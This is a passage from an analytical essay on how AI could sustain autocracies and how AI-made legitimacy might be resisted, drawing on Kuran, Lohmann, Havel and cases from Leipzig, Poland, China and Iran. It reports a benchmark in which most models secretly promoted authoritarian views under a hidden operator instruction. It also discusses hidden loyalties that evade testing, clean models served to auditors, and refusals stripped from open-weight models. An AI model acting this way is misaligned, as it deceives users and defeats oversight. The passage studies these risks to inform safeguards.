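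### The arithmetic of finding dissidents

Anastasopoulos and Lian also argue that prediction has a built-in trade-off, which they call the autocrat's calibration dilemma. A system that looks for future rebels needs a threshold for suspicion. Lowering it catches more rebels but also more innocent people, who may become angry enough to rebel, while raising it spares innocent people but misses real threats.

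The problem is worse because rebels are rare. In one of their examples, a system that is 99 percent accurate scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats. It catches nearly all of them, but it also wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else, or about 10,000 people. Only one in a thousand of those flagged is a threat. The table repeats the calculation for more accurate systems.

| Accuracy | Threats caught | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a threat |
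|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 99.99% | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 99.999% | 10 | 10 | 50% |

Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that a perfect police state is mathematically impossible. They may be right, but the table shows that better AI could make the trade-off much less severe. They also think human checks would create a bottleneck, but a regime could have AI agents examine all 10,000 cases in more detail. A better argument for their side is that nobody can properly measure such a system's accuracy, because the police would have to know who the real rebels were, and people keep changing their behaviour to avoid detection.

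The trade-off also matters less to a ruler who doesn't care about legitimacy. If he is willing to imprison 10,000 innocent people to catch ten rebels, a crude system is good enough, as long as his prisons can hold them all and his security forces can cope with the resulting anger.

### Surveillance can control people without convincing them

During the pandemic, China's health-code apps gave each person a green, yellow or red status that determined whether they could travel. In 2022, people in Henan province tried to protest because they could not withdraw their savings from several rural banks. Local officials reportedly stopped them from travelling by turning their codes red. The number of protesters was therefore a poor measure of public anger, because depositors had been unable to get there.

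Even a clear drop in protests after a government buys surveillance technology would be evidence of control rather than belief in the government's legitimacy, because people also stay home when a locked turnstile keeps them from travelling.

Control of this kind can also fail suddenly. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a "panopticon bluff", in which people obey because they think the state can see more than it really can. The bluff stops working once people see the system make mistakes. In late 2022, after almost three years of strict controls, protests broke out in several Chinese cities. The government dropped many restrictions in December, although it also detained some protesters.

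Iran's government installed AI-driven cameras to identify women who broke its dress code, but many women kept breaking it. The cameras also did not prevent millions of people from protesting in all 31 provinces in January 2026. The government survived that uprising by killing people, with live ammunition and foreign militias among other means, so it still needed people who were willing to shoot. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

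Surveillance by itself was not enough to prevent these protests in China and Iran, but it may have prevented others that nobody heard about, so these cases cannot show how well it works overall. Similar tools exist in democracies. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six AI systems, most of them for surveillance or policing, in countries ranging from the United States to China. They found weak rules against misuse and the pooling of government records for police use in both democracies and autocracies.

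### Dependence on other people's chips

An AI-enabled regime also needs computer chips, which wear out. Anastasopoulos and Lian note that very few companies, led by Nvidia, control the supply of advanced chips and their software, and that a small group of companies also owns the best models. A small autocracy that rented its AI from a foreign company could lose access overnight. If the regime downloaded a model instead, nobody could take it back, but the regime would still need new chips to run and replace it.

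This could give foreigners some of the power that soldiers and clergy used to have over a ruler. It would matter much less to a large country that made its own chips and models. A chip shortage would also take time to have much effect, because existing chips would keep working for years and a regime could use them for policing first.

### If belief fades and coercion does not

Manufactured belief may well fade while automated coercion keeps working or even improves. A simple model shows what this would do to a regime's lifespan. Suppose a regime falls only if its coercion fails and not enough people then support it voluntarily:

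yearly chance of falling = chance that coercion fails × chance that support does not save the regime

In this invented example, human security forces fail in 5 percent of years and automated ones in 0.5 percent. A regime with widespread legitimacy survives 60 percent of these failures, because officials keep working and citizens support it, while a regime without legitimacy survives none.

| Regime | Chance of falling each year | Even chance of lasting |
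|---|---|---|
| Human forces, no belief | 5% | 14 years |
| Human forces, widespread belief | 2% | 34 years |
| Automated forces, no belief | 0.5% | 138 years |
| Automated forces, widespread belief | 0.2% | 346 years |

In this example, an automated regime that nobody believes in outlasts a popular one with human soldiers. Belief still multiplies the automated regime's expected lifespan by two and a half, so a ruler who thought about the distant future would have reason to keep manufacturing it, though one who thought only about his own lifetime might not. The result depends on the assumption that automated forces fail ten times less often, which no regime has tested. A single software flaw could disable all of those forces on the same day, and a regime without legitimacy would have no other defence.

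Such a regime might be less intrusive in one respect. Caplan's chapter *The totalitarian threat* argues that totalitarian governments needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power, and used the rest to try to turn ordinary people into willing servants. A ruler who had given up on making people believe could let them think what they liked, as long as they could not act on it.

Such a ruler would probably be hard to negotiate with. Geddes and colleagues found that 69 percent of ousted personalist dictators, who rule without strong checks from a party or army, went into exile, went to prison or were killed. The figure was 37 percent for leaders of dominant-party regimes. Military governments give up power peacefully more often, but a ruler with an automated army would have few officers to persuade him to leave.

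If someone did remove him by force, the country would probably not become free. Fewer than one in five of the forced breakdowns that Geddes and colleagues studied led to democracy, compared with nearly three-quarters of breakdowns that came through elections or rule changes by insiders. One autocracy often replaced another, so unbroken periods of autocracy lasted a median of 23 or 28 years, depending on the dataset, compared with 14 for a single regime. AI could widen that gap, because a new ruler might quickly discard the old one's doctrine but keep his cameras and drones.

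## How can AI-made legitimacy be resisted?

A government that everyone seems to support can lose that support within months. In September 1977 a CIA study described Iran as an island of stability, and sixteen months later the Shah fled. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) argues that such revolutions surprise almost everyone because people who dislike a government hide it while the opposition looks weak. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the Iranian revolution from exile, privately told associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. Resistance therefore depends partly on whether people can find out how many others share their views, and AI would give a government new ways to stop them from finding out.

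### How apparent consent collapses

In Kuran's model, a person choosing which side to support in public considers the reward for supporting each side, which grows with the number of people already on it, and the discomfort of professing a view she doesn't hold. She ignores whether a revolution would be good for the country, because her own choice will hardly affect whether one happens.

Let *x* be how strongly she privately prefers the opposition, from 0 to 1, and *S* the share of people she expects to support it. If both considerations matter equally and increase steadily, she joins the opposition when:

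S + x > (1 − S) + (1 − x), which simplifies to S > 1 − x

Someone with an *x* of 0.7 joins once she expects more than 30 percent of people to do so. That figure is her threshold.

Kuran applied the same idea to Eastern Europe in *Now out of Never* (1991). The table shows how it works for ten people, each of whom will protest once a certain number of others are protesting.

| Person | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
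|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others needed at first | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| Others needed later | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 |

At first, A protests alone. B and C would each join if they saw two others protesting, but they see only one, so they stay at home, and so does everyone else. Then the police beat up B's brother, and B becomes willing to join a single protester. Once B joins A, C joins them, then D, and soon nine people are protesting and only J stays loyal. Eight people have changed sides in public, but only B's opinion of the government has changed.

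Duck of Minerva's *Tunisia… Egypt… Yemen…* (2011) quotes an account of how protests can spread, in which nobody is protesting at first. An event such as a man setting himself on fire then leads one person to protest, which leads everyone else to join.

The model explains why revolutions are surprising, but it can't predict one, because nobody can observe people's thresholds in advance. It also assumes that joining a crowd gets safer as the crowd grows, which is true only if the security forces won't fire on it.

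### The greengrocer's sign

In *The Power of the Powerless* (1978), the Czech playwright Václav Havel described how ordinary people help maintain the appearance of consent. In his example, the manager of a vegetable shop puts a sign in his window calling on the workers of the world to unite. He doesn't care whether they do. Head office sent the sign along with the vegetables, and he could get into trouble for not displaying it. The sign shows his superiors, and any informers, that he is obedient.

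Havel then imagines a sign admitting that the greengrocer obeys because he is afraid. The sign would be true, but the greengrocer would be ashamed to display it. The slogan about workers lets him hide his fear from himself as well as from his customers. This differs from Wedeen's account of Syria, where the absurdity of official claims helped show that people were obeying. In Havel's account, the doctrine should sound respectable, so that people can repeat it without losing their self-respect.

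Each sign also makes the next shopkeeper more likely to display one. Later in the essay, the greengrocer stops putting up signs and loses his post as manager. His refusal matters because it shows everyone else that refusing is possible, so he corresponds to person A in the table.

A government could use AI to post loyal messages in the greengrocer's name, leaving him nothing to refuse. But if his neighbours knew that AI wrote the messages, they would learn nothing from them, so the government would still want people to put signs in their windows themselves.

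### Leipzig, 1989

On 4 September 1989, about 1,200 people gathered outside St Nicholas Church in Leipzig, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!*. People demonstrated on thirteen consecutive Mondays from 25 September. Lohmann's *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (1997) recounts that turnout peaked at more than 300,000 on 6 November and that the Berlin Wall fell a few days later.

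In *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, Lohmann interprets Leipzig's 42 Monday demonstrations between 1989 and 1991 as a process in which people publicly revealed what they privately knew about the East German regime. Once that knowledge was public, the regime could not survive, and the demonstrations dwindled because there was less left to reveal. A large crowd is most informative when people expected a small one, and when it includes families and office workers as well as known dissidents.

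A large crowd doesn't guarantee success. In 1953 the authorities used Soviet troops to crush a revolt by half a million East Germans. In 1989 the Soviet troops stayed in their barracks, and on 9 October the East German forces in Leipzig let a crowd of tens of thousands march past.

Lohmann also gives a numerical example of how much depends on expectations. Ten people live under a government that will fall if at least three of them revolt. Each would gain 1 from its fall and has a personal cost of taking part, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each revolts if the chance of being the decisive third person exceeds that cost. If everyone with a cost below *C* takes part, the chance that exactly two of the other nine do so is 36 × C² × (1 − C)⁷. Nobody wants to change her decision when this chance equals *C*:

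36 × C² × (1 − C)⁷ = C

The equation has three solutions. The last column below gives the chance that at least three people revolt in each case.

| Expectation | C | Chance that the government falls |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody will revolt | 0 | 0% |
| Very few will | 0.036 | 0.5% |
| Several will | 0.282 | 57% |

The people and what they would lose or gain are the same in every row. A regime that can keep them expecting the first outcome does not have to win their approval.

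Evidence on what the Leipzig protesters expected is weak. In a survey of 1,300 of the city's residents in late 1990, many said they had believed their own participation would make a difference. Lohmann objects that they already knew the protests had succeeded, and might have answered differently if the protests had failed.

### What AI could do to the ten people

A government with AI surveillance might notice B's anger in a message to a friend and arrest B before the next protest. It could also arrest A, or delete every report of A's protest. If B never learns that A is protesting, B stays at home and so do the other eight. Intervening early takes little effort because the sequence depends on the first one or two people.

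Surveillance of private conversation can also keep people from discovering that they agree. People living under dictatorships have often learned what their friends think by talking in kitchens or on walks, but they may stop if they suspect that their phones are being used to listen in. Their silence also hides more discontent from the ruler. Small incidents might then cause no trouble, while a large one, such as a lost war, could release much more anger than anyone expected.

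Faked public support works differently, by making people underestimate *S*. A regime's opponents can use fakes too. In *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs*, Bueno de Mesquita (2010) models a small group that uses violence to convince the public that opposition is widespread. Such a group, or a foreign government, could use AI to invent thousands of angry citizens. If people stopped trusting what they saw online, both sides' fakes would lose their effect, and people would rely more on friends and on crowds they could see for themselves. This would help a regime that could keep people off the streets.

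### Churches, unions and typewriters

In Poland, the Catholic Church let people see how many others were not loyal communists. The state had imprisoned the head of the Polish church in the 1950s but never gained full control of its clergy. When John Paul II, the first Polish pope, visited in June 1979, millions attended his open-air masses, and church volunteers did much of the crowd control. Fourteen months later, strikes on the Baltic coast led to Solidarity, an independent trade union that grew to about ten million members.

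The pope's visit probably gave people confidence, but it was only one cause of the strikes. Higher meat prices set them off, and workers had already struck in 1970 and 1976. Intellectuals had also formed a Workers' Defence Committee to help people the government punished. Zbigniew Bujak, an activist at the Ursus factory near Warsaw, recalled that by 1979 other workers thought he and his friends were crazy, and that he and his friends had begun to doubt themselves. He said Havel's essay then reached the factory and persuaded them to continue. Bujak said this after Solidarity's victories, so he may have given the essay too much credit.

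In December 1981 the Polish government declared martial law, interned thousands of activists and later banned Solidarity. The head of the church urged Poles not to fight back, but parishes helped prisoners' families and hosted independent lectures and plays. Hundreds of thousands of people attended the funeral of Jerzy Popiełuszko, a priest whom secret policemen murdered in 1984. The church helped the opposition survive until 1989, when the government, facing a failing economy and no prospect of Soviet troops, agreed to negotiate. The church did not defeat martial law, and the case shows that coercion can keep a government in power for years after its people stop believing in it.

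Even a church less independent than Poland's can help dissidents. Berliner Zeitung (2025) notes that East German church leaders had come to terms with the state, yet their churches gave peace and environmental groups somewhere to meet, and pastors led the Monday demonstrations. A regime that replaced clergy with chatbots would remove people who could lead protests, as well as their sermons.

Dissidents also published for themselves. Soviet readers of samizdat, which means "self-publishing", retyped forbidden texts with carbon paper and passed the copies on. *A Chronicle of Current Events*, which recorded arrests and trials, circulated this way from 1968, and foreign stations such as Radio Liberty read samizdat to a much larger audience. Nobody knows how many minds samizdat changed, since the people who took the trouble to type it were probably already convinced. But the risk they took gave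 readers a reason to trust the text. A language model could produce a thousand pamphlets at no risk to anyone, and readers might reasonably take them for spam or a police trap.

### Free access to the news was not enough

People given a way around censorship may not use it, although dissidents and foreign broadcasters generally assumed that people wanted the information censors withheld. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2018) tested this assumption with 1,800 university students in Beijing, though a summary of the published version, SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, puts the number at about 1,400. Some of the students got free software for 18 months that let them reach foreign websites China blocks. Nearly half of them never used it, and among students who received only the software, fewer than 5 percent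 used it to read foreign news.

For the first four months, the researchers also sent some students newsletters about foreign websites, then paid them small rewards for answering quizzes about the news. These students' reading of the Chinese edition of *The New York Times* rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week, and they kept reading foreign news after the rewards stopped. This suggests that they had underestimated how useful the news would be, and that fear had not been the main obstacle.

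In one experiment, participants who read uncensored news learned about censored events and became more pessimistic about China's economy. Their trust in the government fell by 21 percent, and they said they were more willing to act to bring about change. They were also 64 percent more likely to plan on graduate school abroad, which could deprive the opposition of some of its best recruits. The experiment measured intentions to act against the government, not actual protests.

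The information did not spread far. If a student who regularly read foreign news knew about a sensitive event, her roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it. Suppose 100 informed students each have three uninformed roommates, and everyone who learns something passes it on at the same rate. The first 100 would inform about 38 others, who would inform about 15 more, and the total would level off at around 160. For the news to keep spreading, each person would need about eight uninformed contacts, because 8 × 0.127 is just over 1. Students may also tell friends, which Chen and Yang could not observe.

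"The Impact of Media Censorship: 1984 or Brave New World?" found in a simulation that China's censorship could survive if many more students had access to the uncensored internet, but not if all of them were also encouraged to read foreign news. David Yang, one of its authors, told the American Economic Association, "We need to tell people where to look."

### Could independent AI replace foreign radio?

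A foreign chatbot has some advantages over the stations that broadcast to Eastern Europe. It can answer a person's own questions at any hour and explain unfamiliar terms. It may also reach some people who would never look for foreign news, such as a student who uses it for chemistry homework and later asks it about a rumour.

Velez and colleagues' hidden persuasion experiment suggests that a chatbot would achieve little by slipping politics into conversations about other topics. But useful or entertaining technology can make a regime easier to live with, as Western television apparently did in East Germany.

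Governments can block foreign chatbots more easily than they could jam every radio signal, and may be able to identify who uses them. A model that runs on a laptop avoids both problems. One person could download it abroad, and others could copy it from a memory stick, much as earlier readers copied samizdat. Its training data would not cover last week's arrests, though, and its answers about older events might repeat the government's version, learned from state media on the web.

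Radio was also better at creating common knowledge, because listeners knew that many others had heard the same report. A chatbot answers each person privately, so it could tell all ten people in the table the truth about the government without B learning that anyone else knew. A published count of protesters, with photographs checked by independent journalists, would be more useful to B.

### Would AI systems refuse to help?

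If enough AI systems refused to work for an illegitimate ruler, they could replace some of the restraint that soldiers and clergy used to provide. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) tested how easily a chatbot's operator could turn it towards authoritarianism, defined as support for harsh treatment of people whom the authorities condemn, submission to authority, and rigid attachment to convention.

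The researchers first asked 17 models to do ordinary writing tasks, such as drafting a policy statement on Saudi Arabia's politics. The finished models endorsed authoritarian views in only about 1 to 8 percent of answers, and Russian and Chinese models did no worse overall than American and European ones. The researchers then gave each model a standing instruction, of the kind users don't see, to promote authoritarian views secretly. Fifteen became more authoritarian. The exceptions were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, which refused outright, and YandexGPT 5, a small Russian model.

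Three of the 17 models were unfinished versions of another model on the list, so a fairer count is that two of 14 finished models resisted. The researchers could not explain YandexGPT's result. The model may just be bad at following instructions, which would be a weak safeguard. The researchers tested smaller, cheaper models from several companies, used only English, and did not try long conversations.

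AI judges scored the answers, and they were cautious. On one of the tests they caught only 38 percent of the authoritarian answers and wrongly flagged 3 percent of the others. The researchers corrected for this with the formula:

true share = (flagged share − 0.03) ÷ (0.38 − 0.03)

If the judges flagged 10 percent of answers, the corrected estimate would be 20 percent. The correction makes some results very imprecise. Without the hidden instruction, the estimate for Grok 4.1 on that test was 52 percent, but the true figure could plausibly be from 34 to 100 percent. This imprecision matters less for the main finding, because the instruction had a very large effect on most models.

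A real propaganda ministry would probably write a subtler instruction, perhaps asking for "balanced answers that respect national unity", which a model could follow without detecting any authoritarian purpose. However, the benchmark did not test requests to help identify dissidents for arrest, which some models that accepted the researchers' instruction might refuse.

Anthropic, like OpenAI, has published relevant rules for its models. The January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude directs the models not to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. To judge legitimacy, the models should consider whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, whether courts or a free press can still hold that person to account, and whether the person is acting openly. The constitution covers Anthropic's general models but not all of its specialised ones. Anthropic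 released Haiku 4.5 some months before this version, so that model's refusals are at best indirect evidence that the rules work.

Forethought recommends training AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help insert secret loyalties into other systems. Following the law is a useful rule while an elected parliament makes the laws. After a takeover, the ruler makes them, and a system following the same rule would obey him. A rule based on legitimacy avoids this problem, but it requires the kind of moral judgement that OpenAI does not want to make for society.

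None of these rules would bind a regime that trained its own model. A regime could also download a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Researchers have repeatedly removed refusals from such models with a little extra training. Propaganda doesn't require the best model either, since Hackenburg and colleagues made a small free model about as persuasive as a leading commercial one. Refusals are more likely to matter for tasks that only the most capable systems can do, such as breaking into an army's networks, and only while a regime cannot copy those systems.

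### Which safeguards are law?

Disclosing training data would help outsiders find state propaganda in it. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The summary lists major sources but would not reveal the copies of scripted articles that Waight and colleagues found on ordinary websites. Full disclosure would reveal more, but companies object that it would expose trade secrets and invite copyright claims.

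Publishing a chatbot's standing instructions could protect users better than labeling it as AI. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who saw a campaign chatbot's instructions were half as persuaded, while a label identifying it as AI made no difference. The AI Act requires companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine, as the label did. It doesn't require companies to show users the instructions, though some publish them voluntarily. An operator could also publish one set of instructions and use another, so inspectors would need to check that the published set is the one in use.

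Audits could look for slanted training or hidden loyalties. Forethought wants auditors to examine the model, its training data and the code that trained it, because a disloyal system might behave well whenever someone tests it. The auditors would need very sensitive access, and a company far ahead of them could probably still hide a loyalty. Einwiller and colleagues point out that a company might serve a clean model to anyone who looked like an auditor and a different one to everyone else. EU law requires developers of the most powerful models to assess systemic risks, and the accompanying code of practice lists harmful manipulation as one of those risks. Neither specifically requires a search for secret loyalties.

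Forethought also recommends that armed forces buy AI from several independent suppliers, so that no one company's chief executive can control all of it. This remains a proposal in the United States and the EU. The suppliers would have to be independent in practice, because two contractors that built their products with the same company's AI could both inherit any hidden loyalty in it. Having several suppliers can also weaken a company's refusal, because the government can look for a more compliant one. In early 2026, Anthropic would not let the US Defense Department use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The administration ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department.

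In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the US Supreme Court held unanimously that the Constitution bars officials from coercing private businesses in order to suppress someone else's speech. Courts have not settled how far this rule protects an AI model's answers. Officials have good reasons to contact AI companies, for example when a chatbot gives the wrong election date, so a ban on all contact would go too far. Requiring officials to publish their requests would be less restrictive. Neither the ruling nor a publication requirement would prevent a government from favouring certain models when it buys AI, as the order against "woke AI" does, or from running its own chatbot.

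Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned AI that uses deceptive or deliberately manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. Prosecutors would struggle to apply this to a chatbot that praised a government with selected but accurate facts, because they would have to prove both manipulation and harm. The act also exempts systems that governments use exclusively for military or national security purposes. A broader ban would catch more propaganda, but if it were vague, a government could use it against its critics' chatbots.

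Protecting independent clergy and journalists does not require understanding AI. The US Constitution protects both, and the European Media Freedom Act, most of which has applied since August 2025, restricts interference with editors and the use of spyware against journalists. Independent clergy and journalists can refuse to endorse a ruler, but they may also choose to endorse an autocrat. Written guarantees also depend on courts to enforce them. China's constitution guarantees freedom of the press and of religious belief, but its courts do not enforce those guarantees.

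### Before and after a takeover

Most of these measures need a court, regulator or company that can refuse the ruler, so they work mainly before power is concentrated. A determined leader could repeal many of them, but Forethought gives several reasons to adopt them anyway. One is that a government cannot rewrite a supplier's contract terms alone. The dispute over Anthropic's models weakens this reason, because it shows that a government can end the contract instead. Forethought also argues that other powerful people who benefit from shared control will resist losing it, and that security measures with few drawbacks are hard to justify removing. Finally, some leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, so removing the opportunity might be enough to stop them.

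Public refusal may still work for a short period during a takeover. On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Legislators climbed fences to get in, and 190 of them voted unanimously to end martial law. Many soldiers were visibly reluctant to use force, and Yoon gave way within hours. The vote was public and came from a body with a recognised right to decide. It also reached soldiers who could change their minds, whereas machines that obeyed only the president would have cleared the building.

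Once a ruler controls the courts and the main AI systems, people have to rely on things he cannot easily destroy, such as friendships, congregations and copies of forbidden texts. New rulers often attack these early. Kuran suggests that revolutionary governments repress even their former supporters because they remember how quickly the last regime fell. Groups whose members already know and trust one another are therefore much more likely to survive than groups that try to form after the takeover.

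Such groups could keep dissent alive for years, as Polish parishes did, without being able to remove the ruler. They would probably have to wait until a succession was disputed, the technicians who maintain the machines refused to cooperate, or the machines failed. Even then, people would need to know that enough others were ready to act.
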